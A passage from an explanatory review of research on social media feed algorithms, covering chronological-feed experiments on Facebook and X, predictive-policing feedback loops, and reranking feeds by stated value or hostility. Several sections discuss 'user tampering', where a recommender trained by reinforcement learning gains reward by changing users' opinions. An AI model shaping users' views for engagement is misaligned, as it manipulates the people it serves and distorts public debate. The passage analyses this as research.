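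Some of the harm may occur even without a feed that learns. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a network of 500 simulated users who could post, repost and follow one another. A language model played each user, with a persona drawn from American survey data. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five popular posts from strangers. When the researchers replaced the popular posts with the newest ones, attention became much more equal, and the most-followed user had on average 56 followers instead of 203. But users still mostly followed people from their own side, and the more partisan ones gained a larger advantage in attention. That advantage was small to begin with, and language models may not choose whom to follow as people do. The result still suggests that people can divide themselves by reposting and following, without a ranking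 that learns from them.

People who post also learn from their audience. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues that this feedback is by far the largest effect of social media. A chronological feed that displays likes would still provide that feedback.

### Can a constraint remove it, and would anyone know?

If a constraint could remove the harm, a developer would have little reason to give up adaptation. Kasirzadeh and Evans examine remedies for a similar problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function, and argue that user tampering has no "quick fix". Several of those remedies work only if the hidden quantity that the system might alter has no effect on what it observes next. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's opinions, which affect every click. Hiding the clicks would leave the system with nothing to learn from.

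Kasirzadeh and Evans think another remedy could work in principle. The developer would model a user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the clicks the model predicts instead of the user's real clicks. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user. But if the user independently became interested in politics, the system would keep withholding political articles because its model was out of date. To update the model safely, the developer would have to distinguish natural changes in taste from those the system had caused, and they consider that problem unsolved.

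Matias and Wright note that companies often announce changes to their algorithms in response to public concern but rarely publish evidence of what the changes achieved.

At least one constraint does remove a harmful loop in simulation, though. Ensign and colleagues repaired their policing model by discarding some of the crimes that police find. The more often the system sends police to a district, the larger the share it discards there. Suppose two districts have equal crime, and police make 90 visits to one and 10 to the other, finding a crime on half of the visits to each. The records show 45 crimes in the first district and 5 in the second. If the system discards 90% of the first figure and 10% of the second, it counts 4.5 crimes in each, which correctly shows that the districts have equal crime.

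Ensign and colleagues applied this filter to a simulation of PredPol without changing the software, and ran the simulation 300 times, each for a simulated year. The predictions were still noisy, but they fluctuated around the correct ratio instead of drifting away from it. The repair depends on police finding crime, and residents reporting it, at the true rate. The researchers acknowledge that crime reporting is noisy and skewed, and that their solution might fail as a result.

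So at least one adaptive system has a known constraint, but the policing filter has limited relevance to recommenders. A recommender could correct its record of what people like by discounting clicks on items it had placed at the top. It could still gain by changing what people like, which is the problem Kasirzadeh and Evans describe.

A constraint also depends on someone being able to detect the harm it is meant to prevent. Outside researchers rarely get access to a platform's own system. They can test changes to a feed through browser extensions, but according to *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), this takes technical skill, money and consenting users. Matias and Wright say that if governments required algorithms to be inspected as cars are, they would lack the testing technology and staff to do it.

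Some harm also outlasts the system. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against predictive policing, describes a programme in Pasco County, Florida. After police arrested a 15-year-old for stealing bicycles, the sheriff's office sent officers to his home 21 times in five months. On visits to other families, officers fined one mother $2,500 after noticing chickens in her yard and arrested a father after seeing a 17-year-old smoke a cigarette. EFF says such arrests made further visits more likely. Deleting the software would stop this cycle but would not refund the fine or clear the arrest records.

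The difficulty of detecting harm is easy to overstate. Saunders and colleagues measured several effects of Chicago's list, and D'Ignazi and colleagues detected a shift in what people read with fewer than 2,000 participants. A platform that finds a problem can also switch its feed to chronological order overnight. The same uncertainty applies to non-adaptive systems. The chronological feed in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation favoured partisan users, though nobody designed it to, and that effect would be just as hard to measure on a real platform. Poor evidence about harm is a reason to be careful with any design that reaches millions of people, but it is a reason to avoid adaptive systems only where adaptation carries the larger risk.

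### What people would lose

Users may not miss adaptation much. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) changed Twitter users' timelines to compare the platform's algorithmic timeline with a chronological one. The change significantly affected what users did but had little effect on their overall view of the platform.

Facebook's own tests suggest a larger loss. Platformer's *How the chronological feed is making a comeback* cites a leaked 2014 report, "Feed ranking is good", which found that users who could turn off the algorithm spent less time in their feeds, posted less, and eventually logged in less often. They may have spent less time there because the feed was worse or because it was less compulsive. The fall in logins is stronger evidence that the service had become less useful to them. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, the researcher Jonathan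 Stray argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Habit could also explain why they return, so the 2014 tests are evidence against avoiding adaptive systems, but not conclusive evidence.

In *Algorithms Are Not the Enemy*, the technology policy think tank ITIF makes a broader case for personalisation. It accepts that algorithms sometimes amplify harmful content, but argues that requiring services to return to chronological order would inconvenience many users and hurt people who earn a living on social media and businesses that find customers there. It points out that streaming services, online shops and search engines also use algorithms to order their content. ITIF objects in particular to an American bill that would have made online services liable for other people's content if they used algorithms to rank or recommend it. It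 argues that services would avoid lawsuits by either abandoning algorithms or suppressing anything controversial, including harmless political discussion. ITIF wants lawmakers to target specific harms instead.

ITIF does not measure these benefits, and it defends algorithms in general, while abstention concerns only those that learn from behaviour. A shop can sort by price, and a search engine can match words, without learning from anyone's clicks. ITIF's argument is stronger for streaming and shopping recommendations, which often depend on what a person or other customers chose before. Users of those services would lose more from abstention, and the risk to public debate is probably lower than in a news feed.

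Other people also lose when a platform stops adapting. Ranking algorithms drew attention to Black Lives Matter in 2020 by responding to people's interest. Matias and Wright report that activists have built software to coordinate such cycles of attention during campaigns. In a chronological feed, activists could still post and organise, but a popular message would reach strangers only if people passed it on. But the same mechanism can work against a minority. Matias and Wright say that algorithms on mostly white platforms have suppressed the views of people of colour, even in communities they had created for themselves.

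Classifiers that learn to recognise abuse are harder to replace. A fixed list of banned words would miss new insults, and human moderators would have to read more of the abuse. Matias and Wright note that hundreds of thousands of people already do this work for poor pay, and that it can badly affect their mental health.

Removing the software does not always remove the bias. PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told the Los Angeles Times that officers without explicit guidance use their own judgement to decide where to patrol, which is also "prone to error and subject to bias". He has an interest in saying so, but an officer who returns to the site of the last arrest does create the same feedback loop as the urn.

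These costs make the middle ground attractive. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by a group of experts on recommenders, calls choosing between today's default feeds and chronological ones "a false choice" because many better designs exist. It recommends optimising for users' long-term value. Someone who favours abstention can agree that better designs exist and still dispute whether they prevent the harm.

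### Who comes near this position

Few researchers who study these harms argue for giving up adaptation altogether. Kasirzadeh and Evans urge "significant caution" in deploying recommenders trained by reinforcement learning until versions exist that protect users against tampering and are practical for companies to run. Their warning does not cover a recommender that only predicts the next click, because it does not plan for later engagement. They also concede that algorithms that account for later effects model the task better than static ones. They suggest research into combining several models, in which the model of users' engagement would not use reinforcement learning but models of other interests, such as those of creators or society, could.

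Matias and Wright go further and accept outright bans in some cases. Their example is the Santa Cruz ban on predictive policing. They call the city Santa Clara, but it is Santa Cruz in the Reuters report they cite, *California City Bans Predictive Policing in U.S. First* (Asher-Schapiro, 2020).

Santa Cruz gave up very little by banning the software. The police department had suspended its use in 2017, when Andy Mills became chief, so it had managed without predictions for three years. The Los Angeles Times reported that studies disagreed about whether predictive policing reduced crime. Mills said that the department had used it "to do purely enforcement" and not to work with residents on solving problems. Even PredPol supported the new rules, saying that its software met their conditions. A remedy may already have been known, because Ensign and colleagues had published their filter three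 years earlier. But they had tested it only in simulation, which is weak grounds for continuing to use predictions to decide where police go.

The ban is also conditional. Under the *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020), the city council can approve predictive policing if it finds that the technology is supported by scientifically validated and peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and liberties, and will not perpetuate bias. Mills told KQED that he supported a ban until such evidence existed. This resembles Kasirzadeh and Evans's position because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. Within a year New Orleans and Oakland had also banned predictive policing, as EFF reported.

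The ordinance covers any software used to predict crime, criminals or victims, whether or not it adapts, so even a fixed formula would need the council's approval. Besides feedback, Santa Cruz was responding to racial bias and the loss of civil liberties, both of which a non-adaptive system can cause.

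## What experiments with chronological feeds found

The most direct way to measure what people gain and lose without adaptation is to give some users of a platform a chronological feed, leave others on the usual algorithmic one, and compare the two groups. Two teams have done this on a large scale, one on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and the other on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023.

The earlier experiment took place during the 2020 US presidential election. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a group of consenting users to a chronological feed for three months and kept a comparison group on the default algorithm. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, some people, including the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, had suggested such a feed to improve Facebook. The researchers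 expected it to reduce polarisation over political issues, according to the same outlet's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, collaborated on the study. Under the agreement described in the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote.

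Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, worked without the platform's help. X let its users choose between "Following", a chronological feed, and "For you", an algorithmic feed that reorders posts and adds others from accounts the user doesn't follow. The researchers assigned active US users to one of the two at random and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. The final sample was 4,965 people. About a quarter of them had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off:

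| Feed before the experiment | Assigned feed | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 626 |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 580 |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 1,918 |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 1,841 |

The researchers compared people who switched feeds with those who started on the same feed and stayed on it. About 85% of participants said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

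### How much people used the feeds

People in the 2020 study used the platforms less without the algorithm. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics, those who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time per day on the platforms than the average monthly user in the United States, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about a fifth less time than the group with the algorithm (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). Both groups were unusually heavy users, so the reduction might differ for people who look at Facebook once a week.

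Fortune (2023) reported that some of that time went to TikTok, YouTube or other sites. TikTok and YouTube also adapt to their users, so if only one company gives up adaptation, its users may just move to competitors' recommenders. This movement also means that the experiment reduced participants' exposure to adaptive systems by less than the change to their Facebook and Instagram feeds suggests.

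The effect on X was smaller. Switching the algorithm on raised Gauthier and colleagues' combined measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

People can use a service less without it being less useful to them. Neither switch on X significantly affected people's wellbeing, and in Wang and colleagues' earlier test on Twitter, users' overall view of the platform changed little. The people who had chosen X's chronological feed before the experiment also used X slightly more often than the rest, and more of them used it for hard news (73% against 68%). The chronological feed seems to have been more useful, at least for them. Most people stayed with the algorithm, but it was the default, so their behaviour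 is weaker evidence of what they preferred.

### What people saw

The chronological feed changed what people saw on Facebook a good deal, and on Instagram less. The Center for Social Media and Politics gives these figures, in which each share is the average across participants' feeds and each change is relative to the algorithmic feed:

| Content | Share of Facebook feed | Change on Facebook | Share of Instagram feed | Change on Instagram |
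|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The largest percentage changes were in content that made up a small share of the feed. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased untrustworthy posts by 68.8%, from 2.6% of the feed, which added just under two posts per hundred. It reduced uncivil posts by 43%, from 3.2%, which removed between one and two per hundred. The two changes were therefore similar in size.

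The chronological feed also showed Facebook users more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But compared with Facebook's ranking, it also increased their exposure to political content from like-minded sources, which makes its benefit to the public sphere less clear. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, a post by solomonmg, points out this result in the study's supplementary material.

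Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first hundred posts that some participants would see on X in the chronological and algorithmic feeds, and a language model to label the posts. News organisations wrote 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3%, against 21.5%) and entertainment accounts (51.6%, against 42.4%). Its posts averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed.

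The algorithm also slightly favoured conservative posts, which made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both feeds, but the algorithm raised their share only from 32.0% to 33.0%.

Someone who wants people to see more journalism would therefore prefer the chronological feed on X, while someone worried about unreliable sources might prefer the algorithm on Facebook. Both chronological feeds order posts by date, but they replace different algorithms and draw on different sets of followed accounts.

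### Meta's emergency changes

Meta also changed Facebook's usual algorithm during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed around the election, some of them to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which affected the algorithm they used for comparison.

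Bagchi and colleagues estimate from a separate Facebook dataset that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election. They argue that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference between the two feeds.

As a rough calculation, suppose that Facebook's ordinary algorithm would have shown a group of people 100 untrustworthy posts, and that the emergency changes cut this to 76. A chronological feed with 68.8% more than that would have shown 128. It would still have shown more untrustworthy content than the ordinary algorithm, but 28% more instead of 69%. This probably corrects too much, because the fall that Bagchi and colleagues measured began on 3 November. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December, so the fall could have affected only 51 of its 91 days.

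The 24% is itself uncertain, because it comes from comparing views before and after the election without a control group, and people's interest in different kinds of news may have changed at the same time. The dates of the known measures also don't fully match the fall in views of untrustworthy news. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 changes, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Facebook stopped demoting posts that matched keywords for voter-fraud claims on 30 November, and stopped demoting likely hate speech and incitement in early December. It brought both measures back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. But the fall lasted until March, so other measures must have continued or something else contributed. Meta has not published the full list with dates.

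*Science*, which published the original study, printed the criticism in September 2024. An accompanying editorial said Meta's emergency efforts might have influenced the study's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues stand by their findings, though they had acknowledged in the paper that a different ranking algorithm might have produced different results.

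The dispute makes it harder to use the study to defend Facebook's normal feed, but it adds little support for the chronological feed. If Bagchi and colleagues are right, an adaptive feed with extra limits showed people less untrustworthy content than either the ordinary algorithm or a list ordered by date. Bagchi's co-author Anthony Paik told Courthouse News that companies can reduce misinformation by modifying their algorithms but may have no financial reason to do so.

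### Effects on political opinion

The chronological feed did not significantly change any of the main political attitudes that Guess and colleagues measured, including political knowledge, affective polarisation and issue polarisation. Jennifer Pan, one of the study's leaders, concluded that the chronological feed is "no silver bullet" for problems such as polarisation.

Other experiments from the same project also changed what people saw without changing their attitudes. One removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which cut untrustworthy content by 30.6%, and another showed people less from like-minded sources. Neither had a significant effect on polarisation. The only loss the researchers detected was that people who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) reports a larger cut of about 70% in content from sources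 that repeatedly publish misinformation, again with no measurable effect on a wide range of outcomes. The extra untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed are therefore unlikely to have changed the average user's beliefs much within a few months.

Averages can hide effects on a minority, though, and exposure to those sources was so concentrated that most participants had little of it to reduce. A misinformation researcher warns in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that large platforms may use the results to exonerate themselves.

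The leaders of the 2020 project, Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why changing the algorithm had so little effect on attitudes. They suggested that three months might be too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people also get information elsewhere. The experiment on X provides evidence for the explanation that the platforms had existed for years, because it included people who were not using the algorithm when the experiment began.

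For those people, switching the algorithm on moved several opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not move them back. These are the changes in percentage points that Gauthier and colleagues found:

| Opinion | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
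| Does not have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All three changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Asking many questions increases the risk that a few will show an effect by chance, so the researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching off moved it by less than 0.02, also in a conservative direction.

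The result for switching on comes from 1,206 people, compared with 3,759 for switching off, and its direction is better established than its size. For policy priorities, for example, the interval runs from 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. The switching-off test had three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain why it found no effect. It would very probably have detected a shift back of anything like 0.12 standard deviations.

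Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such attitudes may be too rigid to change in a few weeks. However, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports a change within a week when researchers re-ranked posts in X feeds by their hostility towards the other party. If Gauthier and colleagues had measured only affective polarisation, they would have found no political effect of X's algorithm.

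### Why switching off did not reverse the change

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, including more from political activists. Users follow some of these accounts and continue to see their posts in the chronological feed after turning the algorithm off.

Suppose someone follows 100 accounts and the algorithm leads them to follow 20 more, which post as often as the rest. If the person then returns to the chronological feed, a sixth of the posts will come from accounts the algorithm introduced.

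The researchers tested this by looking at which accounts 2,387 participants followed. People who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. They did not follow more liberal accounts or news outlets. If they opened their chronological feeds, they would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched during the study would see in theirs. There had been no such difference before the experiment. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

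This is good evidence that the algorithm changes whom people follow, but weaker evidence that the change in opinion lasts, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer that it lasts based on what people's chronological feeds contained and on the long-time users of the algorithm whose views stayed the same without it.

Another possible explanation is that people who were already on the chronological feed react more strongly to an algorithmic one. Switching the algorithm on would then have a larger effect than switching it off, even if nothing persisted. These people had chosen the chronological feed, and they were older, better educated and more often white than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but this group may also have cared more about controlling what they saw, or differed in some other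 way that the survey missed.

Studies in which people leave a platform fit the explanation based on followed accounts, since leaving cuts them off from those accounts too. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which people who gave up Facebook in 2018 became less polarised. A similar study during the 2020 election found less support for Trump among people who left, but the effect missed the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance.

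Switching off an algorithm after years of use therefore doesn't test what would have happened if people had never used it. Participants in the 2020 study had chosen their friends, groups and pages while Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms were selecting what they saw. The lack of change in their attitudes is evidence only about removing an algorithm for a few months after that. Even the chronological group on X can't fully represent people who never had an algorithmic feed, because Twitter introduced its algorithm in 2016 and some of the group had probably used it.

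Whether a developer should avoid adaptation may depend on whether the product already exists. Developers of a new service can learn more from the people who switched the algorithm on, whose opinions shifted in ways they would not have with a chronological feed. If developers remove adaptation from an existing service, they can expect people to use it somewhat less and, at least in the first few months, to change their political attitudes little. Seven weeks on X was not long enough for the researchers to see the influence of past recommendations fade.

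### Whether an unrequested change of opinion is a harm

X's algorithm made people in the experiment more conservative, though none of them had asked it to change their politics. Whether this change is a harm shouldn't depend on its direction. A liberal who was alarmed by it, or a conservative who was pleased, would have to reverse their verdict if another platform pushed people to the left, so a rule that platforms and governments could apply to everyone needs some other basis.

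There is a reasonable case that no harm occurred. Newspapers, friends and campaigners often change people's minds, and the participants chose which accounts to follow. Some of what they read there may have been true and new to them. The chronological feed presumably affected their views too, since posts from news organisations made up more than twice as large a share of it as of the algorithmic feed. The conservative shift is a difference between the two feeds, and the experiment can't show which of them left people with better-founded opinions.

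Ranked feeds differ from newspapers because readers usually know a newspaper's politics and can allow for them. A person who opens "For you" is looking for interesting posts and can't easily tell which ones the ranking has promoted or left out. The same company also ranks posts for millions of people, so small effects on individuals can add up in one direction. Voters rely on each other's judgement when they elect a government, so they have reason to object if a private ranking system influences that judgement in ways no one can see.

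That is a better reason to call the shift a harm than the change of mind itself. It applies equally to a shift to the left, and it means the shift harms the public sphere more than the person whose opinion changed. It also suggests that disclosure would remove part of the problem even if the ranking stayed the same.

X may not have intended this effect. Gauthier and colleagues show what the algorithm promoted but not why, and they cite research that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content years before Elon Musk bought the company. The results also don't show user tampering in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense, because the algorithm could have had the same effect just by promoting posts that many people liked.

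### Effects on the debate as a whole

Both experiments changed the feeds of only some users, at most a few thousand on X and a limited sample on Facebook and Instagram. Participants on a chronological feed therefore still read posts written for an audience that the algorithm selected. If a whole platform gave up adaptation, what people post might change too. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are poorly suited to outcomes of this kind, such as polarisation across a society. Platforms also keep changing, and Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that one-off field experiments on online behaviour are less valuable than he once thought because their findings go out of date too quickly.

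One alternative is to simulate the whole debate. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, by Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, does this for political discussion on Italian Twitter between 2018 and 2022. The model covers politicians, parties and news outlets, and the users who regularly retweeted them. For each user and each account, it calculates:

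expected retweets = posts the user views × share of those posts that come from the account × probability that the user retweets such a post

The simulated chronological feed showed users only accounts they had retweeted the month before, and each account's share of the feed depended only on how much it posted. In the ordinary feed, an account's share also depends on how popular it is with people who retweet similar things to the user.

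An algorithm can raise or lower engagement by changing how many posts a user sees from each account. Suppose a user views 100 posts a month from a newspaper and a politician, and retweets 2% of the newspaper's posts and 20% of the politician's. If the newspaper writes 90% of the posts, a chronological feed produces 90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.2 = 3.8 retweets. An algorithm that divided the feed equally would produce 50 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.2 = 11. One that showed 95 newspaper posts because similar users liked the newspaper would produce only 95 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.2 = 2.9.

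The researchers simulated each of 55 months 10,000 times. The chronological feed lowered engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user per month, but raised it in 33% of the runs. That proportion hardly changed with the number of users who received the feed, which suggests that the outcome was not due to chance in the simulation. The researchers conclude that the effect depended on the month, and that a chronological feed would have raised engagement in about a third of the months.

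The effects on the debate were more consistent. When everyone had the chronological feed, users spread their retweets over more accounts in every run. The accounts' audiences also overlapped more, so the debate was less segregated. Segregation fell in 86% of runs even when only a tenth of users had the feed. Partial use matters because European law gives users of large platforms a right to a feed without profiling, and many of them will never switch it on. The simulation picked the tenth of users at random, but people who choose such a feed may differ from those who don't.

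This adds something the field experiments could not measure. It doesn't contradict them, because two groups can read more of the same accounts and still dislike each other as much as before. The model was less accurate about segregation than about engagement. Its monthly estimates correlated with the real figures at 0.61 for segregation and 0.86 for engagement.

Two of the simulation's assumptions probably lead it to understate the downsides of a chronological feed. It assumes that people would view as many posts as before, although participants in the 2020 study spent about a fifth less time on the platforms. It also assumes that users never retweet an account they did not retweet the previous month, so it omits the benefit of the algorithm introducing people to accounts they like. For the same reason, it leaves out the process that seems to have changed opinions on X, in which people begin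 to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them.

The researchers also used the model to design an adaptive ranking that would not lose engagement. They halved two settings, which gave users with different tastes more influence over what a person saw and made an account's posting frequency matter less. Engagement rose by 3.8 retweets per user. Attention also became more diverse and segregation fell, but these two improvements were only about a tenth as large as with the chronological feed. The researchers halved the settings as an illustration and did not look for the best values, so a better-tuned ranking might close some of that gap.

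## Changing what the system is rewarded for

A feed that ranks posts for engagement typically works in two stages. A model predicts how likely the user is to react to each post in various ways, and a formula combines the predictions into a score:

score = (weight × chance of a like) + (weight × chance of a reply) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. In April 2023 Twitter's model made ten such predictions, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The predictions included the chances that the user would retweet a tweet, reply to it, watch a video in it or stay on it for at least two minutes.

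The model learns its predictions from users' behaviour, but people choose how much each prediction counts. Developers can therefore change what a feed optimises for while letting it keep learning. They can replace engagement with what users say they value, add a social goal or a penalty for harm, or favour items that people on opposing sides both value.

A made-up example shows how much depends on the weights. A feed has three posts to order, and its models have produced these predictions for one user:

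| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance that the user would call it worth seeing | Hostility (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the other party | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| Friend's holiday photograph | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Report on the city budget | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |

Suppose a like counts for 1 and a reply for 10. The developer can leave the score at that, add 3 times the chance that the user would call the post worth seeing, or subtract the hostility:

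| Score | Attack | Photograph | Report | Top post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Attack |
| Engagement plus stated value | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.66 | Report |
| Engagement minus hostility | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.16 | Photograph |

Each score puts a different post first, although the predictions are the same. The size of the new weight matters too. If stated value counted for 2 instead of 3, the attack would still come first, with 1.30 against 1.20 and 1.16, even though the company could truthfully say that its ranking took users' wishes into account.

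### Ranking by what users say they value

People often react to things they would rather not see. In Twitter's internal tests, engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological timeline did. Milli and colleagues studied whether people also valued the tweets. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their algorithmic timelines. The researchers mixed these with the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed and asked participants about every tweet.

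The engagement ranking selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Anger in the tweets increased most, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 across political ones. After reading the algorithm's selections, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other political side and 0.08 better about their own.

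Participants wanted to see tweets like the engagement algorithm's slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The engagement ranking of political tweets was worse for both usefulness and the public sphere, although these two goals are often thought to conflict.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on users' answers. Each tweet scored 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets formed the new timeline. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement timeline.

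The new timeline had fewer partisan tweets almost entirely because it showed fewer from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed built on stated preferences might therefore give people a more one-sided picture of politics. The new timeline also made no significant difference to how people felt about either side, compared with the engagement timeline.

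Research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found the opposite for race and religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to members of their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion partly by reflex but favour their own party on purpose. If so, asking them to reflect would correct only their bias toward their own race or religion.

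The simulation is a weak test of what a platform could do. It was exploratory and chose from about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might welcome civil posts from the other side if the pool contained more of them. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible answers, and the simulation first broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell greatly and people did not see more from their own side than in the other timelines.

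That version combines a personal goal with a social one. Chenyan Jia and colleagues had proposed ranking by "societal objective functions", which score posts for a value such as support for democracy. Platforms rarely learn users' stated preferences. Few users answer surveys or press a "Do not recommend" button, so the developer has to predict the answers, usually from engagement. A social goal avoids this problem because a classifier can score every post for hostility without asking anyone.

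### Penalising hostile posts

Jia and others tested such a goal on the real feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

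A language model checked each political post for eight features: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices, support for undemocratic candidates, support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust, social distance from opponents, and biased evaluation of politicised facts. Posts with at least four counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of participants' feeds before the intervention.

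The experiment lasted ten days. For the first three, a browser extension left everyone's feed alone. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and inserted extra ones for others, with a separate control group for each. All the outcomes in this table use scales from 0 to 100, and each figure is a difference from the control group:

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
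|---|---|---|
| People, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, while using X | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger while using X | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using X | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The results are statistically significant and in the direction the researchers predicted. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans in how they responded. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

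The size of the effect is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and the one for the fall is just as wide. A 23% increase in hostile posts seems to have changed warmth as much as a 91% cut did, which is hard to explain if the effect simply grows with exposure. The changes in anger and sadness no longer appeared in the survey taken after the experiment.

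Reducing hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people visited X, how long they stayed or how much they posted. Piccardi and colleagues think any effect on engagement would be small. But people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, against 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, against 4.96%. Neither difference was significant, though losses of that size would matter to X if they were real.

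This result differs from the earlier experiments, where chronological feeds left affective polarisation unchanged. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the findings are compatible. He says that changing which side people hear from often does little, while changing how much animosity they see has a measurable effect. A chronological feed changes both only as a side effect of ordering posts by time.

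Both professors consulted by Science Media Centre Spain warn against generalising from a short test in a heated campaign. The test also included only people who used X in a browser and saw a fair amount of politics there. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist quoted in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization*, says the effect might fade or build up over time.

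That headline also goes beyond what the experiment tested. Piccardi and colleagues measured the effect of seeing more or fewer hostile posts than X's algorithm normally shows, not how many of those posts appeared because of the algorithm. In their data, hostile posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts got more than non-political ones. A feed ranked by engagement might therefore show more hostile posts mainly because it shows more political posts.

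### Favouring what both sides value

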